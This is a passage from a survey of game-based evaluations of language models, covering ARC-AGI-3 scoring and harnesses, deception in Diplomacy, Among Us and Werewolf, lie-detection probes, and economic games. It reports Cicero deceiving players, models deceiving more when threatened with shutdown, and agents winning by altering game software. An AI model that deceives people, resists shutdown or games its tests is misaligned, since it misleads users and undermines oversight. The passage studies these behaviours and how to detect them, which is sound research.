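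The first version of the test had 250 puzzles. The best models of 2023 generally followed the instructions well, unlike GPT-3, and newer models mostly played better than older ones. Chalamalasetti and colleagues inferred a wide gap between models and people, but they assumed, without testing it, that people would score near the maximum.

Anyone can write new puzzles for these games, so a model is unlikely to have seen the one it gets. The games themselves may still be familiar. People have published much advice on good opening guesses in Wordle, and a model can apply it to a word that no earlier puzzle has used. Taboo also depends on general knowledge, since a player needs to know something about rivers to describe one.

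### Games that a model invents

gg-bench, a benchmark from 2025, changes the rules as well as the puzzles. A language model writes the rules of a new two-player game in English and then writes the program that runs it. Other programs practise the game against themselves, learning by trial and error, and serve as opponents. The model under test receives the rules, the current position and a list of valid moves, and chooses one.

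GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 9 per cent of their games. o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, averaged 31 to 36 per cent. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The list of valid moves removes most of the difficulty that the chess experiments measured, so the models lost mainly because they played poorly. It is harder to judge how poorly, because a win rate depends on the opponent's strength. This is a problem for Werewolf and Diplomacy too, but here no person has played the game, and a trained program can be far better or far worse at it than a person would be. The games may also recombine familiar parts, because a language model trained on text about existing games invented them.

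GVGAI-LLM, also from 2025, uses arcade-style games. Designers describe each game in a compact programming language, which lets them add games and levels quickly. The model receives every scene as a grid of text characters. Models from that year often misjudged where things were and failed at basic planning.

Neither project settles how different a game has to be to count as new. Under the practical criterion in *ARC-AGI-3*, two games probably have too much in common if the shortest program you can write to solve both is at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. The foundation used this test while building a set of games in which even the rules are withheld from players.

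### ARC-AGI-3: no rules and no stated goal

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In each game the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action per turn. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any of the 4,096 cells. Nothing moves between turns except short animations that follow an action, so quick reflexes do not help.

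The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. They do not explain what the keys do, which cells form an object, or what counts as winning. A player has to try things, notice what changes, infer the aim, and then plan how to reach it.

Every game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine mechanics the player has already met. The designers allowed only knowledge they regard as basic to human thinking: objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They excluded numbers, letters, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Even the names of the games are meaningless codes, such as ls20, so that players can't get clues from them.

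Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play solves the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for a competition. It designed the private games to be harder and to share few mechanics with the public ones. It does not accept results on the public games as official scores, because anyone can study those games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 by replaying human solutions.

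Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. In that sense, people can solve every game, as the foundation states, though a typical person might not finish all of them.

### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a person took when seeing the game for the first time. The foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes someone near the middle as the human baseline. If that person needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the level score is

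*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

The foundation caps the score for levels that the model solves much faster than the human baseline, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the game's score. An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is an average of its level scores, with more weight on later levels. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

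Suppose a model completes three levels out of five.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model actions | Level score | Points towards the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The model gets 15 per cent for the game. If it had matched the human baseline on the three levels it completed, it would have got 40 per cent. Squaring penalises extra actions heavily, so a model that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions gets only 25 per cent. To save money, the foundation also stops a model that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. Any completed level is therefore worth at least 4 per cent of its possible score, and a model that would have finished after the cutoff is counted as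 failing.

Only actions that affect the game count toward the score. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, although the foundation reports the cost of each run beside the score.

A score of 100 per cent means completing every level about as efficiently as that middle-ranked person, which few people would manage across all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The average is presumably this low because many testers left levels unfinished, while the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it.

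### From half a per cent to nearly full marks

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its score as 0.51. The next generation did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

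The scores rose within a few months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, and according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The most recent figures, which the foundation released on 4 December, are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

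| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list of results gives 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. It must come from the adapter, because the model's standard score is 81.2.)

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points under standard conditions, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points with the adapter.

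Press coverage of GPT-6 Astra often compared its score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own first report made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still an eightfold rise in less than two months.

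### What a model remembers between moves

OpenAI explained the gap in July, when it was trying to understand why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, yet it could barely play these small puzzles. OpenAI examined some of the model's attempts and attributed the low scores to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes on them, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Second, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single grid takes up about 4,000 characters, so the record could hold fewer than 50 grids.

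OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's earlier work. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI does not give separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell which mattered more. The company also has an interest in showing its model at its best, but the foundation's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support its explanation.

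Those tests varied how much the model reasoned before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

(Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.)

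With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and more reasoning helped a great deal. It also made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, which preserves the reasoning itself and uses compaction, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in that setup with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW. A likely explanation is that a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has little to work out on each turn, while one that loses them has to reconstruct them.

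The Standard score therefore measures both how well a model learns an unfamiliar game and whether it can write notes good enough to continue from. Writing such notes is useful in its own right, but the adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can discover a new game's rules, because the Standard harness can make a model fail even after it has discovered them.

### Why ARC Prize reports both scores

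At launch the foundation decided against special harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's general ability, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. Its early tests had supported this decision by showing that strategies designed for some games did not carry over to others. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, and the foundation then tried these harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness.

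This is a good reason to reject a harness that contains hints about the games. It does not apply to the Provider Adapter, which only preserves the model's own work. According to TNW, the adapter uses documented features open to any developer.

Another objection is that providers offer different features, so an adapter gives each company's model different conditions. François Chollet, who started the ARC tests in 2019, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" in comments reported by The Decoder, but found it acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear. The foundation now publishes both scores and labels the conditions for each. The Standard harness lets readers compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it.

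Harnesses made by outsiders can do more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 98.98 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. That score is somewhat inflated because they used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Still, the best official score on the private games was far lower at the time, so the result was an early sign that the models could do much more than the leaderboard suggested.

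Smaller models have improved as well. In the summer of 2025, the foundation held a trial competition with three hidden games. The winning entry, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 per cent with a network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. It relied on wide search to come across a solution. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition too, with 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It runs an open model for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its guesses about a game with short runs of actions, then saves confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files it can consult later.

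Agents that can write and run code can also try to win by changing a game's software instead of playing, as agents have done in some other experiments. These cases show that rules limit play only if the software enforces them. ARC Prize found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra had tried to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran.

### Can AI play a game it has not seen?

Julian Togelius, a New York University researcher who has long worked on games and helped create GVGAI-LLM, has argued that AI fails at games it has not seen. Earlier game-playing programs give his argument some support. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed separate training for each, so its superhuman play at one game did not mean it had learned to play games in general.

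Results at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 seemed to confirm this, since models that could write working software scored about half a per cent on puzzles that many people finish in minutes. The foundation's own explanation was that the reasoning of these models depends on how well their training has covered a subject, and that human reasoning is not limited in this way.

The scores since July contradict the argument in its general form. GPT-6 Astra played private games without being told the rules or the goal, and scored 62.7 per cent even under the less favourable harness. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Astra wrote out at least part of its model of the game, whereas researchers had to search the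 activity of Othello-GPT for a representation of the board.

Defenders of the argument could reply that the games were new but of a familiar type. Anyone could study the 25 public games from March onwards, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of imitations, as the foundation had warned. But someone who practises on one set of puzzles and then solves a different set has learned something general, at least within that kind of puzzle. If a model had practised this way, the claim would be limited to games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, but the result would still not be recall of the private games.

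Every game in this format is turn-based and deterministic, with a fixed goal. ARC Prize itself says that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The scores are little evidence of how well a model would play fast arcade games or games that take a person a hundred hours. There is some evidence from outside the format. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data could have included plenty about the first one.

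## Werewolf, Diplomacy and Among Us: lying where the rules allow it

Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, players in Werewolf, Diplomacy and Among Us know the rules and face others who try to mislead them about their intentions. In Werewolf and Among Us, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and win by passing for ordinary members of the group. In Diplomacy, everyone knows who commands which country, but players bargain in private and may break their word. To do well, a model has to persuade others and decide whom to believe.

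No program can list the legal sentences in a conversation the way it can list legal chess moves. But the experimenter has a full record of the players' roles, movements and orders, and can check some of what players say against it.

| Kind of statement | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|
| A claim to hold a certain role | the role the player received |
| A claim to have been in a certain room | the log of movements |
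| A promise to support an attack | the orders the player then gave |
| A remark that someone seems nervous | nothing |

A mismatch between a player's statement and the facts or their later moves does not prove a lie, because the player may have been mistaken or changed plans. In their study of *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define lying as intentionally stating something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for advantage. By these definitions, a player who misleads others by steering the discussion towards a harmless truth is deceiving them without lying.

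### Cicero and its promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Meta's Cicero, published in Science in 2022, combined a planning program with a language model trained on messages from human games. The planner predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages that fitted those plans. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players with more than one game.

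Meta meant Cicero to be honest, so Cicero's messages were supposed to match the moves it was planning when it sent them. Cicero could still break a promise if its planner later found a better move. Simply comparing its promises with its orders would count every such change of plan as deception.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Peter Park and colleagues showed that Cicero had deceived people despite this training. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. A change of mind can't explain this, because the plan came before the promise. In another game, Cicero was absent because of a technical failure but said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. No set of orders could have exposed that lie. Park's group collected cases but did not calculate a rate, so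 we don't know how often Cicero deceived people.

### Among Us: a judge for every action

Among Us takes place on a spaceship. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's text version, five crewmates carry out tasks while two impostors pretend to work and kill crewmates when no one is watching. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step time limit.

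The prompt gave the models the rules, their role and the advice to think carefully about strategy, but no examples of deception. To count deception, the researchers had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each step of 400 games, including the player's role and private reasoning. It scored lying and deception separately from 1 to 10. Few scores fell between 3 and 7, so the researchers reduced them to yes or no.

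The judge's instructions define lying only by whether a statement is factually correct, although the researchers' definition requires intent. The deception label does depend on intent, but the judge knew who the impostors were, and the label closely matches that role. By these measures, crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth to gain trust.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed the meetings in 1,100 games of Among Us. Impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. Counting false statements would therefore miss most of the deception in these games, and counting wins would also be a poor way to measure it.

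### Werewolf: how wolves talk

In Werewolf, the wolves choose a victim each night, and all the survivors debate and vote to eliminate a suspect each day. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, added the game to their Game Arena in February 2026. Each model plays both sides, so the game tests its ability to deceive and to detect deception (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking at the time, which reflects how well models play rather than how often they lie.

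*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the players' language in 150 Chinese games among 12 models. Each game had 12 players, including three ordinary wolves, four ordinary villagers and special roles such as the seer, who can inspect other players and is expected to report the results. Comparing the whole teams would pick up the effects of such duties as well as any signs of deceit, so the researchers compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, which left 3,185 of the 5,404 public statements.

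A speaker's role in Werewolf is a poor label for a lie, because a wolf may state facts and a villager may be wrong. Studies that use this label without checking whether the statements are true describe only how models talk when they play wolves.

The differences were small. After adjusting for the model and the length of the statement, wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty. They used 0.074 more certainty words per 100 words, or about one extra in 1,350. An apparent increase in emotional language came almost entirely from *tai*, the Chinese word for "too", which the dictionary counted as emotion when one wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". Without *tai*, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002.

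Five language models then tried to identify the speaker's side from single statements and were right 60.8 to 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Cui and colleagues also took 200 moments at which a villager had spoken and had six models write new statements for each, once as a villager and once as a wolf told to talk like a villager. With the same public conversation, the wolf versions contained 0.164 more expressions of certainty per 100 words. The change in instructions must have caused the difference, but it altered both the role and the speaking goal, so their effects can't be separated.

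*WOLF* (2025) labels Werewolf statements differently, by having both the speaker and the other players judge each one. The speaker has access to its own intention, at least in principle, and the others' judgements show whether they suspected anything. But a model that deceives the other players could also mislabel its own statements.

### Why a win rate depends on the other players

An impostor that wins 60 per cent of its games may be a skilled liar, or its opponents may be gullible. Rating systems try to correct for this. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player *i* has a positive strength *s*ᵢ, and

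P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose three players have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 4/6, or 67 per cent, and the third with probability 4/5, or 80 per cent. The second beats the third 67 per cent of the time. If the second plays 80 per cent of its games against the third and the rest against the first, it will win about 60 per cent overall. If those proportions are reversed, it will win about 40 per cent, although its strength is still 2.

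The strengths are unknown, so a program finds the values that make the observed results most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter. Ratings usually appear on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player of strength *s* has a rating of 400 log₁₀ *s* plus a constant, so doubling the strength adds about 120 points.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this model to combine ten games from the Game Arena into one ranking of 39 language models. The games include chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game played in teams, but not Werewolf. Each match between two models counts as a win, a draw or a loss, worth 1, ½ or 0. Poker had 29,932 results and chess had 8,838, so the researchers divided the weight of each result by the number of results for that game to make all ten games count equally.

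They also saved money by scheduling fewer matches between models whose order was already clear. This cut the number of matches by about 62 per cent, to 147,015. The table shows part of the November 2026 ranking, with each model's chance of beating the leader as implied by the ratings.

| Model | Rating | Implied chance against the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 41% |
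| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna (last) | 77.8 | 12% |

Second and third place are too close to separate because their margins of error overlap. Plomecka and colleagues also warn that the ratings depend on which models and games are in the pool. A single rating can't show that players are good at different things. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings, but Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82.

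Even within one game, a player's rating or rank can depend on the opponents and the scoring method. *CHSM8* (2026) first rated chess models only on their results against the program Stockfish. When it instead fitted one strength per player to all the games, its own models gained about 115 points. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a card-game study, two agents change places depending on whether they are ranked by Bradley–Terry or by matches won. Bradley–Terry, unlike a count of matches won, gives more credit for a crushing win than for a narrow one.

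Team games make it even harder to measure one player. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model a "Deception Elo" based on its results as an impostor and a "Detection Elo" based on its results as a crewmate. The system compares an impostor's rating with the average rating of the crewmates. An impostor rated 1,700 against crewmates averaging 1,500 should win 76 per cent of the time, so it gains only 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a defeat.

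Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the other models, but were not clearly better at detection. The researchers took this as a sign that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection. The game's design could explain some of this difference. An impostor is one of two on its team and a crewmate is one of five, so a single skilled crewmate has less influence on the result. Crewmates' ratings would be closer together even if models varied as much in their skill at detection as at deception.

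A model can also raise its Deception Elo by killing unseen or running out the clock. Mirakhor (2026) therefore built AmongUs-X to find out whether models deceive or win by other means. Over more than 8,700 games, the software asked players at fixed points in each meeting what they believed. Researchers can use the answers to check whether a false statement changed anyone's mind.

### Permission to lie

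Bluffing at poker does not make someone dishonest, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that includes bluffing. A model told to play a werewolf and win is in a similar position. Its lies may show skill at the game or obedience to the prompt, but neither implies that it would deceive a user who asks for help with a tax return. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) connects this point to Huizinga's idea of play as a world set apart, which game designers call the magic circle. It argues that models recognize games and behave in ways that do not carry over to real use. The models' training data also includes many strategy guides for these games.

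Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that Among Us requires deception, but consider it a good proxy for situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goals. The game is a reasonable test of ability, because a model that repeatedly fools capable opponents can deceive, whatever its reason for doing so. However, a model that fools other models may not fool people, and the ability to deceive is only weak evidence of how often a model would do so when nobody has asked it to.

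Researchers have tried to measure models' inclination to deceive by removing some of the features that permit lying in these games. In LieCraft, by Olson and colleagues, five players secretly choose at the start of each mission whether to be cooperators, who work for the group, or defectors, who sabotage it for a possible bonus. The rules stay the same across ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. If models deceived only because they recognized a game, they should defect most in the fantasy setting.

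Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly fits this prediction. It cooperated 76 per cent of the time in the fantasy setting and at least 98 per cent in eight of the other nine. Qwen2.5 cooperated 12 per cent of the time in the fantasy setting and at least 71 per cent everywhere else. But Gemma3-12B did the reverse, cooperating 92 per cent of the time in the fantasy setting and 31 per cent in a financial crisis. Averaged over all 12 models, cooperation was 60 per cent in the fantasy setting, compared with 73 per cent in the other nine. It was lowest, at 54 per cent, in the financial crisis, so a game-like setting cannot be the whole explanation. (All ten versions still had cards, points and rules, so none of them hid the fact that it was a game.)

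*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested the effect of permission to lie. Agents in a game about sustainability announced what they would do next, and the researchers compared each announcement with the action that followed. The two differed 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it. Both figures may overstate lying, because the measure also counts honest changes of plan. Agents announced peaceful intentions and then attacked in at most about 2 per cent of cases.

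Casey and colleagues removed the deceptive role. In their game, Four Bridges, four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents and nothing to three or more. An agent who chooses the fourth, the death room, loses a point. One agent is told which room this is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. The informed agent can warn the others and still get 2 points by agreeing with them on who goes where.

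Eight recent models each played the informed agent 49 times, and 73 per cent of the runs counted as deceptive. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad enough to include keeping silent. Grok 4.6 mostly kept silent or went along with a plan that sent someone to the death room, while the two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent. Only one of the 392 runs was classified mainly as a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. The impostors in Among Us likewise misled others far more often than they stated falsehoods.

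When Casey's team told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. The first change may have had more effect because it made silence easier to notice. The warning about permanent death may have had less because the models still treated the death as part of a game.

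Models playing to win do not always lie. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three models in a guessing game. None deceived under the basic rules, and the deception rate stayed below 1.3 per cent when the prompt defined what counted as losing. Under a threat of shutdown, the rate rose to 26.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent for Qwen-3-235B, while GPT-4o still never deceived.

The wording of a situation can also make models more selfish. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic dilemmas, making them look more like game theory exercises, choices that served the common good fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. By contrast, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) rewrote a hidden-role game as a realistic scenario, and its main findings did not change. Those findings concern what models infer about other players, and the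 setting may affect these inferences less than it affects models' willingness to deceive.

### From the game to a lie detector

Games can also supply examples for training probes as lie detectors, because the game record makes false statements easier to identify. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest texts from outside the game, then applied it to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, playing Among Us. The probe scored a random deceptive step above a random honest one 99 per cent of the time, and the figure for lying was 94 per cent.

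The test may have been too easy, because every impostor's prompt states that the player is an impostor and the deception label closely follows that role. The probe could therefore have detected the role instead of deception, a possibility that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso mention. A baseline like Garg's, with a classifier given only the words, would help to rule this out.

Changing a model's internal activity provides stronger evidence that honesty in the game has something in common with honesty elsewhere. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried to steer impostors towards honesty in this way, but the impostors either carried on as before or produced nonsense. A later attempt with the same model, Llama 3.3, succeeded. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering only the two impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from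 about 49 per cent to 95 per cent with one method and 80 per cent with another. Casey and colleagues used the first method on a Qwen model in Four Bridges and reduced its deceptive behaviour to zero.

To monitor real systems, detectors have to carry over in the other direction, from games to work. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, one of which used the Among Us software. They trained probes on this mixture and tested them on agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. On one set of these tasks, the best probe scored a random harmful step above a random innocent one 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

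This shows that artificial examples of lying can help to catch misconduct in more realistic work, but it doesn't show how much Among Us contributed. No source could supply more than 8,000 transcripts, so the game made up at most 5 per cent of the total. To isolate its effect, a researcher would have to train one probe on the game alone and another on everything else.

Other detectors have generalized poorly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that they often fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs, and that they respond to features that only correlate with lying. This is a particular problem for data from Werewolf or Among Us, where every lie comes from a model playing a role. A probe trained only on such games could learn to detect role-play and then miss a model that lies to a user when it isn't playing a role.

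## Economic games: do models choose as people do?

Researchers can check a chess move against the rules and a claim in Among Us against the game's log. In the standard economic games, the rules allow every choice and no choice is simply correct, so researchers compare a model's choices with records of what people chose. A model passes if, over many runs, it picks each option about as often as people do.

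These games are closer than chess to what Feldman and Bucchiarone wanted, because they involve fairness, trust and cooperation. If models reproduced human choices in them, social scientists could test an experiment on a model before paying people to take part, or even use models instead of people.

### Three games about fairness and cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these points, with the row player's first:

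| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player who defects gets 10 instead of 8 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 5 each instead of the 8 they would each get by cooperating. Both should still defect if they know they will play exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the tenth round, so both should defect then. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the ninth, so both should defect then too, and so on back to the first. Economists call this argument backward induction.

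In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) offers a share to the second (the responder), who can reject it, in which case neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder accepts one dollar because it is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers no more.

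Economists use these games to study fairness and cooperation because assuming self-interest gives an exact prediction for each one, so any departure is easy to measure. A proposer may offer half out of fairness or out of fear that a lower offer would be rejected. A dictator's offer can't be rejected, so comparing the two games helps to separate these motives. A responder who rejects a low offer gives up the amount offered to punish unfairness.

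### Chatbots and 88,595 people

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 88,595 people who had played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The human players were mostly students and came from more than 50 countries. Each chatbot played every role in six games 30 times. The researchers could not pay a chatbot, so they asked how it would behave.

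GPT-4 was more generous than most people. It offered an equal split in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. In the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 91.7 per cent of sessions, compared with 76.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 45.1 per cent for people. As responder in the ultimatum game, it most often accepted as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would do.

Mei and colleagues ran a version of the Turing test in which they drew one choice at random from the chatbot's record and one from the human record, then checked which was more common among people. Averaged over eight roles, GPT-4's choice was more common in 45.2 per cent of draws and the person's in 31.3 per cent, with ties in the rest. From this they found GPT-4 indistinguishable from a random human.

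The test favours a player who always makes the most popular choice, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If 55 per cent of people defected, a program that always defected would tie in 55 per cent of draws and win the rest, but it would be a poor model of a population in which nearly half cooperate. This bias explains part of GPT-4's success. In the prisoner's dilemma, where it usually made the less popular choice, it won only 3.8 per cent of draws.

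### Ten rounds with the same partner

Akata and colleagues had five models play two-player games over ten rounds, against each other and against simple programs. GPT-4 scored best overall and did especially well in the prisoner's dilemma, mainly because it was unforgiving. When its opponent defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Relabelling the options or adding a cover story made little difference. But when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, as people do when told the same thing.

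GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other option reverses this. People often settle into taking turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it more points, so it matched a turn-taking partner only half the time. By the fifth round it could correctly predict the partner's next choice, but it did not use the prediction until the researchers had it write one down before each move. It then coordinated better in games with people, and more of the 195 participants took it for a human.

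This is mixed evidence that models choose as people do, and it is hard to reconcile with Mei's results. In Mei's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 often went back to cooperating even when its partner kept defecting. Mei and colleagues used the instructions written for students, while Akata and colleagues gave only the payoffs, named the options F and J, and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. We don't know which of these differences mattered.

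### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game designed to show how many steps ahead people think. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

Asking for 20 is safe. But if the other player asks for 20, asking for 19 brings in 39. If the other player has worked this out and asks for 19, asking for 18 brings in 38. The steps continue down to 11, which nobody can undercut, so the best reply to it is 20 and the cycle starts again. In the level-*k* theory of reasoning, a level-0 player makes the obvious choice, and a player at any higher level gives the best reply to a player one level below. Here a request for 20 − *k* suggests *k* steps of reasoning.

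Since every number has a better reply, the game has no equilibrium in which both players simply pick a number. It does have one in which both choose at random with the right probabilities. A request for *x* earns *x* plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for *x* + 1. A request for 20 always earns exactly 20, so every other number the players use must also earn 20 on average:

- 19 + 20 × P(20) = 20, so P(20) = 5%
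- 18 + 20 × P(19) = 20, so P(19) = 10%
- 17 + 20 × P(18) = 20, so P(18) = 15%
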